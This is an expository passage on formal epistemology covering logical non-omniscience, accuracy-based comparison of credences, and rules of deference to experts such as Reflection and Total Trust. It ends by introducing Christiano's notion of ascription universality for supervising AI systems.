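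When all eight combinations are open, however, many weightings fit the same three credences, and a judge may expect E1 to score better under one weighting and E2 under another. Pettigrew says that a choice is required of someone if it is best under every weighting that fits her credences. By that rule, some judges cannot rank E1 and E2.

Dogramaci objects that this sort of theory is empty because it never requires certainty about anything, since any proposition might be false as far as somebody can tell. Pettigrew replies that even if there is no proposition that *everyone* has to be certain of, each person still has to be certain of what she herself has established. For example, a logic teacher who has proved a formula many times has ruled out every world in which it is false, so she is irrational if her credence in it falls to 0.5.

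That reply seems right, but it lets us require very little of people who do no reasoning. Hacking and Pettigrew criticise such people using a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good, who proved that free information never makes a person's expected results worse, and improves them if it might change her mind. Someone with credence 0.25 that 3,001 is prime expects a Brier penalty of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.19. She can reduce this to 0 by dividing 3,001 by the fifteen odd primes up to 53. She ought to do so if the gain is worth more to her than the effort, and judging that requires knowing how much time a given gain in accuracy is worth.

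The theorem also explains why an ideal reasoner knows all of logic but not how the die landed. Reasoning takes it no effort, so it should settle every question that reasoning can settle, but looking at the die may still take effort.

### Opaque sentences and finite fragments

Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal keeps the ordinary axioms of probability but changes the language they apply to. It treats a sentence of the form "A entails B" as a single opaque unit, like "it is raining", so the axioms don't determine its credence. To give the sentence some of its meaning, Garber requires zero credence in the case where A and "A entails B" are both true and B is false.

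Garber wanted to explain how an old observation can support a new theory. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein was already certain of this, so taking it into account again couldn't make him more confident of his new equations for gravity. But in 1915 he learned that his equations entail the extra rotation.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that he had started with these credences:

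| | Equations entail the rotation | Equations don't entail it |
|---|---|---|
| Equations true | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Equations false | 0.2 | 0.5 |

His credence in the equations is 0.3. When he proves the entailment, he rules out every column but the first, and his credence rises to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A coherent reasoner in the full language could not learn the entailment, because it would have been certain of it from the beginning.

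Garber's reasoner is still omniscient about anything that follows from the meanings of "and", "or", "not" and "if" alone. It must be certain of every such tautology, even one thousands of symbols long, because only the entailment sentences are opaque to it.

Haim Gaifman (2004) restricts the language further. His reasoner has credences only in a finite set of sentences, and these credences must respect the logical connections that can be proved using only those sentences. Suppose the set contains "3,001 is prime", "7 divides 3,001" and "if 7 divides 3,001, then 3,001 is not prime". A reasoner who is certain of the third sentence must have credences in the first two that sum to at most 1. She can still be unsure whether 7 divides 3,001, because the steps of the division aren't in the set. If we add them, her credence that 7 divides 3,001 must fall to 0.

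This makes a limit on computing power part of the definition of coherence. One drawback is that all of a person's reasoning at a given time has to fit into one small language. That language is hard to identify for real people, because they can usually think of one more relevant sentence.

### Impossible worlds

A world in which 7 divides 3,001 is an impossible world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* notes that people often introduce such worlds as ways things could *not* have been. Hintikka thought that some of them look possible to people with limited reasoning ability, and so belong among the worlds that these people can't rule out. It is difficult to specify which impossible worlds to include.

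In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper discuss two ways of using impossible worlds to avoid assuming logical omniscience. The first admits every impossible world. Then for any two different sentences there is a world where the first is true and the second isn't, so believing one thing never commits anyone to believing another. The second approach admits only worlds that obey some logic weaker than classical logic. People are then omniscient about the weaker logic, which is hardly more realistic. This approach also misdescribes a computer program that searches for classical proofs, since the program uses all the classical rules but runs out of time.

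Veikko Rantala found a more structured set of impossible worlds, which Hintikka used to measure logical competence. Rantala treats the phrases "for every number" and "there is a number" as draws from an urn that contains all the numbers. "For every number there is a larger one" takes two draws. In an ordinary world the contents of the urn stay the same, but in Rantala's worlds they may change after a certain number of draws. If they stay the same for the first five draws, sentences that need five draws or fewer behave normally, but sentences that need more may not. A more competent reasoner considers only worlds where the contents stay the same for more draws.

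In *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, Jago objects that sentences without any draws always behave normally, so the reasoner still knows every tautology of "and", "or" and "not". He also doubts that one number can measure a person's competence, because a logician may prove a complex theorem after months of work and then have trouble with a simpler corollary.

The philosopher Schwarz has a more basic complaint. He missed that his chess move allowed an easy checkmate, and he asks whether he gave some credence to an impossible situation in which the move was safe, and what that situation could have been like. Perhaps his opponent's bishop couldn't move, or perhaps the attack wasn't a threat at all, but he finds no answer plausible. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that Max Cresswell's influential version of the approach can be repaired, but that the repaired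 version amounts to a theory on which people simply accept or reject sentences.

These objections are a serious problem for anyone who wants impossible worlds to explain what a belief *is*, but they seem less serious for a judge who only wants to calculate expected penalties. She needs to know whether the move is safe in each case and how much weight the case gets, but not what the bishop was doing, because that doesn't affect the penalty.

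### How easy steps add up to omniscience

In *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, Bjerring proves that a natural compromise, keeping only the worlds whose impossibility a sensible person could miss, fails if worlds are complete. A world is complete if, for every sentence, it makes either the sentence or its negation true. The compromise would exclude a world where it is both raining and not raining, which is obviously impossible, but keep one where Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample, which took centuries to rule out. Bjerring calls an inconsistency blatant if reaching a contradiction takes at most one step of reasoning, and subtle if it takes more.

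Consider a world where these four sentences are true:

1. A
2. B
3. If A, then (if B, then C)
4. Not C

They are inconsistent, and showing this takes two steps. The first gets "if B, then C" from 1 and 3, and the second gets C from that and 2, which contradicts 4. But a complete world containing all four is blatantly inconsistent, because it also has to settle whether "if B, then C" is true. If it is true, combining it with 2 gives C in one step, which contradicts 4. If it is false, one step from 1 and 3 produces a contradiction.

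Bjerring shows that this always happens in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". If a complete world contains no blatant inconsistency, the ordinary rules for "not" and "if" hold in it, and those two words are enough to define the other two. The truth values of the world's simplest sentences then fix all the rest, just as they do in a possible world, so the world is consistent. Excluding the blatantly impossible worlds therefore excludes all the impossible ones, which brings back omniscience about propositional logic.

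One could allow incomplete worlds, in which "if B, then C" is neither true nor false. Bjerring leaves this option open, but it doesn't help anyone who also wants people to believe all the easy consequences of their beliefs. Bjerring and Skipper give the argument. In a proof of 1,000 easy steps, a person who believes the premises also believes the first line, because it follows easily. The second line follows easily from what she now believes, so she believes that too, and so on to the conclusion. Anyone who believes every easy consequence of her beliefs therefore believes every consequence that a chain of easy steps can reach.

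The result about complete worlds doesn't apply to Hacking's approach, for two reasons. A personally possible world only has to settle the propositions that the person has a credence in, and "if B, then C" may not be one of them. The approach also excludes a world only when the person has actually refuted it, however easy it is to refute. As a result, it permits some obvious mistakes until the person notices them, and any criticism of her for not having looked has to rest on how much effort the reasoning would have taken.

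### Counting the steps

Bjerring and Skipper's own solution distinguishes what a person believes now from what she can come to believe by reasoning. If something follows easily from a logically competent person's beliefs, they want her to be able to answer yes immediately when asked whether it is true. She doesn't need to have believed it before she was asked.

Their model includes impossible worlds of every kind, even absurd ones, and adds a count of reasoning steps. Suppose that in some world the only true sentences are "if p, then q" and "not q". One step of reasoning can extend it to a world where "not p" is also true. A person believes a sentence after n steps if every world she considers possible can be extended to include that sentence in n steps or fewer.

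The steps add up, so if she can come to believe p in one step and "if p, then q" in two, she can reach q in four, since the inference itself takes one more. Someone whose limit is ten steps can reach at most the tenth line of the 1,000-step proof straight away. She can go further only from the new state of belief she is in after doing that work. This blocks the collapse, because being able to take any one step doesn't make her able to take a thousand at once.

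The model allows a person to lack a belief that follows in a single step from her other beliefs. The collapse argument shows that something like this is unavoidable for anyone who isn't omniscient. Jago accepts this conclusion in later work, but he finds such oversights bizarre and holds that it is never determinate which ones a person has. Bjerring and Skipper can say which beliefs she lacks and still count her as competent, since she can form the missing belief as soon as it matters. Mai (2024) has since developed a similar logic.

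Counting steps of reasoning works for outright beliefs but doesn't supply credences, so it can't replace the judge's expected scores. It does fit well with personal possibility, because steps of reasoning are one way to describe how a person comes to rule out worlds. Hacking and Pettigrew say what her credences should be like once she has ruled some out, but not how she gets to that point.

### Fragmented belief

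Another approach keeps ordinary possible worlds but gives up the idea that a person has a single set of beliefs. In 1982 David Lewis described how he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. No possible world makes all of this true. Lewis's explanation was that his beliefs came in fragments, each consistent, and that different fragments guided him on different occasions.

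Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo develop this idea by pairing each task with the information a person can use for it. For example, someone may fail to think of an English word that ends in "mt", but say yes at once when asked whether "dreamt" is one. She had the information all along but could use it for only one of the two tasks. Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising than impossible worlds because he thinks he had the information he needed at the chessboard but couldn't access it.

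Each fragment is still fully coherent, but the fragments no longer have to be combined. This works well for Lewis's street, but mathematical uncertainty is harder to explain. If 3,001 is prime, it is prime in every possible world, so no fragment gives this a credence of 0.25. Robert Stalnaker adds that a person may be uncertain whether the *words* "3,001 is prime" express a truth. That can vary between possible worlds, because the words could have had other meanings. Bjerring thinks that combining fragments with Stalnaker's proposal has serious problems.

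Fragmentation would also complicate the use of a reference perspective. A judge with fragmented beliefs may rank E1 above E2 when she uses one fragment and below it when she uses another. To say that E1 is more accurate from her perspective, we would then have to specify the task she was doing when she compared the two.

### Guesser and Tester

Personal possibility is the easiest of these constructions to use for comparing beliefs. Suppose a judge wants to compare two people's beliefs about whether 3,001 is prime. All she knows about primes near 3,000 is that they make up about one in four of the odd numbers there, and she has no reason to treat 3,001 as unusual.

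Guesser has credence 0.99 that the number is prime, whatever the number is. Tester divides the number by 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. If any of them divides it evenly, his credence that it is prime is 0. Otherwise it is 0.65. The judge knows both methods but hasn't done the divisions.

She can calculate how often an odd number will pass Tester's checks. Two-thirds of odd numbers aren't divisible by 3, four-fifths of those aren't divisible by 5, and so on up to 13, so the fraction that pass is 2/3 × 4/5 × 6/7 × 10/11 × 12/13 = 0.38. Primes make up 0.25 of the odd numbers near 3,000, and all of them pass. A number that passes is therefore prime with probability 0.25/0.38, or about 0.65, which makes Tester's probability a sensible one.

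| Case | Judge's credence | Guesser's Brier penalty | Tester's Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,001 is prime | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.1225 |
| It is not prime, and fails a check | 0.62 | 0.9801 | 0 |
| It is not prime, but passes all the checks | 0.13 | 0.9801 | 0.4225 |

If we weight the penalties by the judge's credences, Guesser's expected penalty is about 0.74 and Tester's is about 0.09. The judge expects a penalty of 0.19 for her own credence of 0.25, so she ranks Tester above herself and Guesser far below.

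Because 3,001 is prime, the last two rows of the table are logically impossible, and an ideal reasoner would give them no weight. It would give Guesser a penalty of 0.0001 and Tester a penalty of about 0.12, and conclude that Guesser's belief is better. Guesser was closer to the truth about 3,001, but that would be a poor guide to who does better on the next odd number, 3,003. That number equals 3 × 7 × 11 × 13, so Tester gets a penalty of 0 and Guesser gets 0.98.

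The judge's estimates are accurate over a longer run. Of the 50 odd numbers from 3,001 to 3,099, 12 are prime and another 7 pass Tester's checks without being prime. Guesser's average penalty over the 50 is 0.74 and Tester's is 0.09, which both match, to two decimal places, what the judge expected.

Her ranking also holds if she learns what Tester found. If she learns that 3,001 passed his checks, her credence that it is prime rises to 0.65. She then expects a penalty of about 0.34 for Guesser and 0.23 for Tester.

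This depends on her figure of one in four. A judge who knew no more about 3,001 but started out more than about 88% sure that it was prime would expect Guesser to do better. Such a judge might believe that numbers ending in 1 are nearly always prime. She can still meet every requirement of coherence over personally possible worlds, because her credences in "prime" and "not prime" can add up to 1 and she may give no weight to anything she has ruled out. Some later methods, such as logical induction, add requirements about learning from questions already settled. A judge who had checked a few dozen numbers ending in 1 would have found that most of them are not prime.

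## When one perspective should trust another's beliefs

The judge who compared Guesser and Tester ranked Tester above herself. She could do so because she didn't yet know what credence Tester held after his checks. A coherent judge always expects her own credences to score better than any others whose numbers she knows. Theories of when one set of beliefs should trust another depend heavily on whether the judge knows the other credences' numbers or only a description of them, such as "whatever he ends up believing".

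### Why every coherent judge prefers her own numbers

David Lewis wrote about this kind of self-preference in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). An inductive method is a rule for estimating facts about unobserved cases from observed ones. Because accuracy is a quantity, people can use a method to estimate how accurate various methods are, including the one they are using. Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimates, it is at least as accurate as any rival, and he thought it would be unreasonable to adopt any other kind.

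Lewis found that, under certain assumptions, exactly one method in a family proposed by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap is immodest. Sometimes that method is the one that projects the observed frequency, so that after a single toss landing heads it gives credence 1 to heads on the next toss. Lewis thought nobody could reasonably adopt that method, and concluded that his assumptions, including the measure of accuracy, needed another look. Under a strictly proper score, every coherent set of credences is immodest, so requiring immodesty doesn't narrow the choice at all.

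Suppose a judge has credence 0.5 that it will rain tomorrow. She expects a forecaster to announce either 0.9 or 0.1, and considers the two equally likely. She thinks it rains 90% of the time after a forecast of 0.9 and 10% of the time after a forecast of 0.1. She expects a Brier penalty of 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41 for the fixed credence 0.9, and the same for 0.1, compared with 0.25 for her own credence. But for whatever credence the forecaster announces, she expects a penalty of only 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

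This preference is consistent with strict propriety, because "whatever the forecaster announces" is a different number in different circumstances. Once the judge hears the announcement, her own credence becomes 0.9 or 0.1, and she again prefers it to every other known number.

### Reflection, and experts who doubt themselves

In this literature, an expert is anything whose opinions someone should defer to, such as a better-informed person, the objective chances, or the credences that a body of evidence supports. The most natural rule of deference is Reflection: on learning an expert's exact opinions, one adopts them. Let E be the judge's expectation function and E1 the expert's, whatever it turns out to be. For any particular expectation function e that the expert might have, and any quantity X, Reflection requires

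E(X | E1 = e) = e(X).

The left side is the judge's estimate of X after learning that the expert's opinions are exactly e. The judge in the rain example follows this rule for rain.

Reflection breaks down if the expert might be modest, meaning not certain that its own opinions are the expert ones. Suppose one candidate is 70% sure that she is the expert. A judge who learns that she is the expert, and adopts her opinions, must then be 70% sure that she is. But the judge has just learned this, so the judge's credence has to be 1.

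Dorst's *Evidence* gives an example in which either you or Imani is the expert. Imani is certain that she is, and you are undecided. Suppose you learn that the expert, whoever it is, has credence 0.5 that Imani is the expert. Reflection requires you to have credence 0.5 too. But Imani's credence is 1, so the expert must be you, and your credence that it is Imani should fall to 0. You have learned something that the expert didn't know when forming the opinion.

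Dorst argues that good evidence sometimes requires even a real expert to be unsure what it supports. Suppose you and your colleague Disa look at two spoons, and you become 70% confident that the top one is longer. You know that she has the same evidence, and then you learn that she is less confident. If you had been certain that the evidence supported 70% confidence, you would conclude that she had misread it, and you would learn nothing about the spoons from her opinion. So if you ought to take her disagreement seriously, you ought to have been unsure what the evidence supported. The argument won't convince the few philosophers who think that someone who has read the evidence correctly should ignore Disa, but most people would want to allow for such modest experts.

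### New Reflection and the anti-expert

A popular repair, New Reflection, takes account of what the judge has learned and the expert hasn't. On learning the expert's exact opinions, the judge adopts the opinions that the expert would have after learning the same thing:

E(X | E1 = e) = e(X | E1 = e).

This handles the Imani case. If you learn that the expert is undecided, you ask what an undecided expert would think after learning the same thing. That expert would conclude that it isn't Imani.

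In *Deference Done Better* (2021), Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues agree that deference requires New Reflection but show that New Reflection isn't enough. Their example needs only two possibilities, that Ruth is the expert or that Omar is. Each has credence 0.2 that they are the expert and 0.8 that the other is. A judge has credence 0.5 in each possibility. The expert, whoever it is, is therefore 80% sure of the wrong answer.

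The judge nevertheless satisfies New Reflection. If she learns that the expert's opinions are Ruth's, she becomes certain that Ruth is the expert, and Ruth would too if she learned the same thing. The rule constrains what the judge thinks of the opinions the expert *would* have after learning this, but it hardly constrains what she thinks of the expert's current opinions, which are very inaccurate. The expert is certain to get a Brier penalty of 0.64 on the proposition that Ruth is the expert, while the judge gets 0.25. If the judge lets the expert bet a dollar for her on who the expert is, the judge is certain to lose it.

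If Ruth is instead 90% sure that she is the expert and Omar is 80% sure that he is, both are still modest. The expert's penalty is 0.01 if Ruth is the expert and 0.04 if Omar is, so the judge expects a penalty of 0.025. She should clearly prefer the expert's opinions to her own, although Reflection doesn't allow it.

A simpler rule would have the judge trust an expert when her own credence equals her best estimate of the expert's. That gives the wrong answer in both cases, because she would trust the bad expert and not the good one. Her estimate of the bad expert's credence in Ruth is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, which matches her own. For the good expert, it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, which is higher than her own.

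| Does the judge satisfy the rule? | Both candidates 20% sure of themselves | Ruth 90% sure, Omar 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | No | No |
| New Reflection | Yes | Yes |
| Credence equals estimate of expert's credence | Yes | No |
| Value | No | Yes |

### Deferring on decisions

Under Value, the rule in the last row, a judge values an expert if, for every choice she might face, she expects to do at least as well by letting the expert choose for her, using the expert's beliefs and her own payoffs, as by taking any of the options herself. Dorst and colleagues compare this to giving someone power of attorney. If the expert is certain to be immodest, Value and Reflection are equivalent. Otherwise, Value is weaker than Reflection and stronger than New Reflection.

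It also excludes a kind of Dutch book. Suppose the judge plans to adopt the bad expert's credences. Before she does, a bookmaker sells her a ticket for 10 cents that pays $2 if Ruth is the expert, which she thinks is a bargain. After the switch, he offers her a bet that wins $2 if Omar is the expert and loses $2 if Ruth is. If Ruth is the expert, the judge is now 80% sure that it is Omar, so she accepts the bet and loses the $2 that her ticket wins. If Omar is the expert, she is now 80% sure that it is Ruth, so she declines the bet and her ticket is worthless. Either way, she loses 10 cents. A bookmaker can set a trap like this exactly when a judge plans to switch to an expert she doesn't value.

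It would be hard to check Value directly, because there are infinitely many decisions to consider. Total Trust puts the requirement in terms of beliefs. On learning that an expert's estimate of a quantity is at least t, the judge's own estimate must be at least t:

E(X | E1(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t.

Total Trust avoids the problem with Reflection by using "at least" instead of an exact value. Learning that an expert's credence is exactly 0.5 can lower the judge's credence if the judge thought the expert's might be higher, which is why your credence in Imani fell to 0. Learning that it is at least 0.5 excludes only lower values. The expert's credence that Imani is the expert is either 0.5 or 1, so you learn nothing new from "at least 0.5", and your credence stays at 0.5, as Total Trust requires. Because the rule also covers the negative of every quantity, the judge's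 estimate must be at most t on learning that the expert's estimate is at most t.

It matters that Total Trust covers all quantities. Dorst had earlier proposed a rule called Trust, which covers only credences in propositions, including conditional credences such as the credence in rain given that the wind changes. He conjectured that Trust was equivalent to Value, but he and his colleagues later used a computer to find a counterexample. It has three possible worlds, and the expert's credences are different in each.

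| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's credences | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Expert's credences if world 1 is actual | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Expert's credences if world 2 is actual | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Expert's credences if world 3 is actual | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Payoff of a gamble | $29 | −$3 | −$13 |

The judge satisfies Trust. For example, if she learns that the expert's credence in world 3 is at least 0.45, she rules out world 2, and her own credence in world 3 rises from 0.27 to 0.61. But the expert would accept the gamble in all three worlds, expecting to gain $6.90, $0.30 or $0.60. The judge expects to lose 26 cents by accepting it, so she would rather decline it herself. She therefore violates Total Trust, which requires her to estimate the payoff at 30 cents or more because she already knows that the expert's estimate is at least that high.

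This can happen because no single proposition corresponds to the gamble. If we draw the possible credences over three worlds as points in a triangle, a threshold for a quantity is a straight line across the triangle. Thresholds for single propositions are always parallel to a side, and thresholds for conditional credences always pass through a corner. The gamble's line does neither, and it separates the judge from all three possible experts.

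### Why Total Trust and Value are equivalent

Dorst and colleagues prove that a judge totally trusts an expert exactly when she values it. The proof that valuing the expert requires Total Trust is short. Suppose Total Trust fails for some quantity X, so that on learning that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, the judge would estimate X at less than t. Now suppose the choice is between X and a fixed sum slightly below t. The expert chooses X exactly when its estimate of X is at least t, and in those cases the judge thinks X is worth less than the fixed sum. She therefore expects to do better by taking the sum than by letting the expert choose, so she doesn't value the expert.

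For the other half, suppose the judge totally trusts the expert but, in some decision, expects a particular option to do better than letting the expert choose. Define an option's advantage as its payoff minus the payoff of whatever the expert would choose. For simplicity, assume that no possible expert ever finds two options tied for best. The following steps lead to a contradiction.

1. The judge's estimate of the option's advantage is above 0. At least one possible expert must agree. Otherwise the judge would know that the expert's estimate is at most 0, and Total Trust would require hers to be at most 0 too.
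2. Look at every option and every expert the judge considers possible, and find the largest estimate that any of these experts has of any option's advantage. Call this estimate M and the option B. By step 1, M is above 0.
3. Any possible expert whose estimate of B's advantage is M must think B is the best option. If it preferred another option, its estimate of that option's advantage would be even larger than M, which is impossible.
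4. So if the expert's estimate of B's advantage is at least M, the expert chooses B, and B's actual advantage over the expert's choice is exactly 0.
5. On learning that the expert's estimate is at least M, the judge must therefore estimate the advantage at 0. Total Trust requires her estimate to be at least M, which is above 0.

### Experts nobody can trust

Some experts fail this test for every judge. Suppose there are three candidates, and the only question is which of them is the expert. Candidate 1 has credences 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in candidates 1, 2 and 3. Candidate 2 has 6/16, 8/16 and 2/16, and candidate 3 has 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. All three seem reasonable, since each thinks they are the most likely to be the expert.

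One gamble wins $5 if candidate 1 is the expert, loses $1 if candidate 2 is, and loses $10 if candidate 3 is. Candidate 2 expects to gain about 12 cents and would accept it, while the other two would decline. So the expert accepts the gamble only if candidate 2 is the expert, and then the gamble loses $1. No judge who thinks each candidate might be the expert should let the expert decide whether to take it. If candidate 2's credences were 5/16, 8/16 and 3/16 instead, candidate 2 would decline too, and a judge with equal credence in all three candidates could totally trust the expert on everything.

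Dorst and colleagues found the exact condition. Each candidate's credences must be a weighted average of the credences the candidate would have on learning that he or she is the expert and the credences of the other candidates who he or she thinks might be the expert. In the good version of the two-person case, Ruth's credence of 0.9 in herself is 7/8 of the certainty she would have on learning that she is the expert, plus 1/8 of Omar's credence of 0.2 in her. In the bad version, any such average is between 0.8 and 1, so her credence of 0.2 in herself fails the condition.

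Total trust also requires the judge's own credences to be an average of the candidates' credences, so whether an expert deserves trust depends partly on the judge. Someone who was already 95% sure that Ruth is the expert couldn't totally trust even the good version, because they would know that the expert is at most 90% sure of it.

### Trust as expected accuracy

The judge's attitude to accuracy leads to the same rule as choosing by decisions, which may seem too practical a basis for a theory about accuracy. Levinstein proved this for a single proposition. A judge expects the expert's credence in it to be at least as accurate as her own under *every* continuous, strictly proper score that rewards getting closer to the truth, exactly when two conditions hold for every t. If she learned that the expert's credence is at least t, hers would be at least t, and if she learned that it is at most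 t, hers would be at most t.

In *Accuracy, Deference, and Chance*, Levinstein (2023) uses accuracy to argue for a trust principle about objective chance. Chances can also be modest, because some theories allow a small chance that events will unfold in a way that would have made today's chances different.

The word "every" in this result is essential, because Dorst and colleagues show that a better expected Brier score isn't enough for trust. In a weather version of one of their examples, a judge has credence 0.4 in rain. She thinks a forecaster is equally likely to say 90% or 40%, and that it rains in 80% of the cases where the forecaster says 90% and never when the forecaster says 40%. She expects a Brier penalty of 0.165 for the forecaster and 0.24 for herself.

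But suppose a ticket paying $1 if it rains costs 85 cents. The judge would decline it. The forecaster would buy it after saying 90%, and the judge expects each such purchase to lose 5 cents on average. We can think of a strictly proper score for a proposition as the average loss from betting on it when the price isn't known in advance. Different scores give more weight to different prices. If a score gives enough weight to prices between 80 and 90 cents, the judge expects to be more accurate than the forecaster.

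Even when all these scores agree, they guarantee trust only about propositions. In the three-world example, the judge expects the expert to be at least as accurate as she is on every proposition, but she wouldn't let it decide about the gamble. Building on work by Catrin Campbell-Moore, Dorst and colleagues also scored estimates of quantities. For any quantity, a judge totally trusts an expert's estimates exactly when she expects them to be at least as accurate as hers under every strictly proper score for estimates. Under one such score, which mostly penalizes an estimate for being on the wrong side of zero, the judge expects a penalty of 1.08 for her own estimate of the gamble's payoff and 1.11 for the expert's.

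This avoids having to choose between the Brier and logarithmic scores, which ranked the detective's beliefs about Tom, Dick and Harry differently, because the judge has to expect the expert to do at least as well under both. It also makes trust difficult to achieve. A philosopher who thinks the Brier score is the only correct measure of accuracy can accept the theorem but will see no reason to care about the other scores. Such a philosopher could expect someone to be more accurate and still not want that person to decide for them. Dorst and colleagues think this counts in favour of allowing many measures, since it is natural to say that we let experts decide because we expect them to be more accurate.

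The proof for estimates considers one quantity at a time. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari, 2023) gives a more direct proof with a single score for a whole set of beliefs, using a measure developed by Konek. This measure treats every quantity as a gamble and counts two kinds of mistake: accepting a gamble that loses and refusing one that doesn't. The penalty for each mistake is the amount at stake, and the score is a weighted total of these penalties over all possible gambles.

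When the judge compares the expert's expected score with her own, gambles on which they agree cancel out. If she totally trusts the expert, she expects to gain, or at least not to lose, from gambles that the expert would accept and she would refuse, and she expects no gain from gambles that the expert would refuse and she would accept. So she expects the expert's score to be at least as good as hers, however the gambles are weighted. If Total Trust fails for one gamble, it also fails for a range of gambles close to it, and she expects to beat the expert on a score that gives that range enough weight.

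### Trusting someone on one subject

Few experts deserve trust on every subject. A weather forecaster may predict rain very well but be no help in predicting share prices. To trust someone on one subject, a judge needs to satisfy Total Trust and its "at most" version only for quantities that depend on that subject.

Suppose Alice forecasts rain and always says 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. You think there is a 40% chance of rain tomorrow, and your expectations about her forecasts are the same as if you had to pick one of these 300 days at random:

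| Alice's forecast | Days | Days with rain | Your credence in rain after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 75% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 25% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 0% | 80 | 0 | 0% |

If you hear that Alice says 75%, your credence in rain becomes 70%, so you don't follow Reflection. But if you hear only that she says *at least* 75%, your credence becomes 90/120, or 75%. You satisfy Total Trust about rain at this and every other threshold.

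You would also let Alice bet for you. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 72 cents. On your own, you would never buy it. Alice would buy it on the 120 days when she says 75% or 100%. Her overconfidence loses you $2 over the 100 days when she says 75%, but you make $5.60 on the 20 days when she is certain, for a net gain of $3.60. Whatever the ticket's price, you do at least as well letting her bet as betting on your own. You would do better still by hearing her forecast and then deciding for yourself, since you would buy only on the 20 days when she is certain and keep the full $5.60.

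Alice needn't be modest for any of this. She may be certain of her own credences and expertise. This is consistent with the result that Value and Reflection are equivalent for immodest experts, because that result is about trust on *every* subject. Suppose the 72-cent ticket is on sale only when Alice says 75%. She would always buy it, and you would expect to lose 2 cents each time, so you wouldn't let her decide. The payoff depends on what Alice says as well as on the rain, and you don't trust her about that combination.

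Dorst and colleagues conjecture that you trust someone on a subject exactly when you are willing to let them make the decisions that depend only on that subject. They show that this willingness implies trust, but leave open whether trust implies willingness. Their accuracy theorem already applies to one quantity at a time, so you can expect Alice's rain forecasts to be more accurate than your own credence without having any view about her other opinions.

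In *Local and Global Deference*, Gallow compares two versions of Reflection. In one, the judge defers after learning the expert's credence in a single proposition, and in the other, after learning all of the expert's credences at once. The versions differ in an example by Haim Gaifman, in which three worlds form a circle and the expert always splits its credence evenly between the actual world and the next one. A judge with equal credence in the three worlds agrees with the expert's credence in any one proposition when she learns only that credence, but if she learns all of them, she can work out which world is actual and so disagrees with the expert. Gallow proves that the two versions differ only for experts with this kind of circular pattern, and that the difference disappears if we also include the result of an unrelated coin toss. He concludes that philosophers can safely ignore the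 difference.

### Judges who are not logically omniscient

The theorems that Dorst and colleagues and Molinari prove about Total Trust assume that the judge and every possible expert are coherent, and that there are finitely many possible worlds. If those worlds are all logically possible, a judge who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic can't totally trust a mathematician who might doubt a theorem that follows from them.

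The proofs only calculate averages over a finite list of cases, so the cases don't have to be logically possible. We can use Hacking's personally possible worlds instead, provided that the judge's and the expert's credences are both coherent over them. The judge who hadn't checked whether 3,001 is prime can then totally trust Tester on that question. His credence is either 0 or 0.65, and if she learns that it is at least 0.65, she moves to 0.65 too. She doesn't trust Guesser, because she already knows that his credence is 0.99 and hers is still 0.25. We can therefore use the theorems for mathematical questions, but only over a list of cases that somebody has already written down.

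*Logical Induction* (2016) proves something similar for a reasoner that isn't logically omniscient and keeps revising its credences in mathematical statements. Roughly, the reasoner's present credence in a statement, given that its credence at some later time will be above p, is at least p. The result is approximate, with an error that disappears in the long run. It also requires a slightly blurred threshold, so that a later credence just above p counts only partly as above it.

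*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) calls the version with a sharp threshold false and undesirable. Exact information about a later credence could cause trouble. For example, a statement might be true exactly when the reasoner's later credence in it is below 0.5. Anyone who learned that credence exactly would know whether the statement was true, so they would have no reason to adopt the credence. The theorem concerns a reasoner's trust in its own later credences, so it doesn't show when to trust somebody else's.

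Total Trust also compares an expert only with the judge. If a judge totally trusts two experts, she expects each to do at least as well as she would, but she may still expect one to be more accurate under the Brier score and the other under the logarithmic score. She may also stop trusting an expert after learning more. For example, you might prefer Alice's credence to your own before hearing her forecast, but prefer your 70% once you know that she said 75%. Christiano's relation of epistemic dominance is stricter, because it requires E to keep trusting E1 whatever E is told about E1 and E2.

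## Ascription universality: the definition step by step

In January 2019, Paul Christiano tried to define what it would mean for one system to know everything that a simpler system knows. He wanted this definition because people who train an AI system have to judge what it does, and they may miss a problem that the system has information about. *Towards formalizing universality* considers schemes in which a large team of people, or a debate in front of a human judge, supervises the system. Whether these schemes keep working as AI systems improve seems to depend on whether the team or the debate can follow any reasoning that the system uses.

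Christiano calls the property he wants ascription universality. In his notation, A is the question-answering system that supervises, and C is any sufficiently simple computation. Roughly, the property means that a judge should rely on A's beliefs whatever she hears about C's. Making this precise requires a way for the judge to tell what A and C believe, even though C may be a program that never states a belief.

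### Reading beliefs off a computation

To find out what A believes, we choose a language, such as English, and ask A questions in it. If we ask whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs like 11 and 13) and A answers "probably", we count that as A's belief. This method would fail for someone who speaks only Spanish, or for a liar. But people who want to use A as a supervisor need its answers, so a belief it can't or won't state is of little use to them. A may also have beliefs that English has no words for. We can infer something about these if they affect its answers to questions we can ask.

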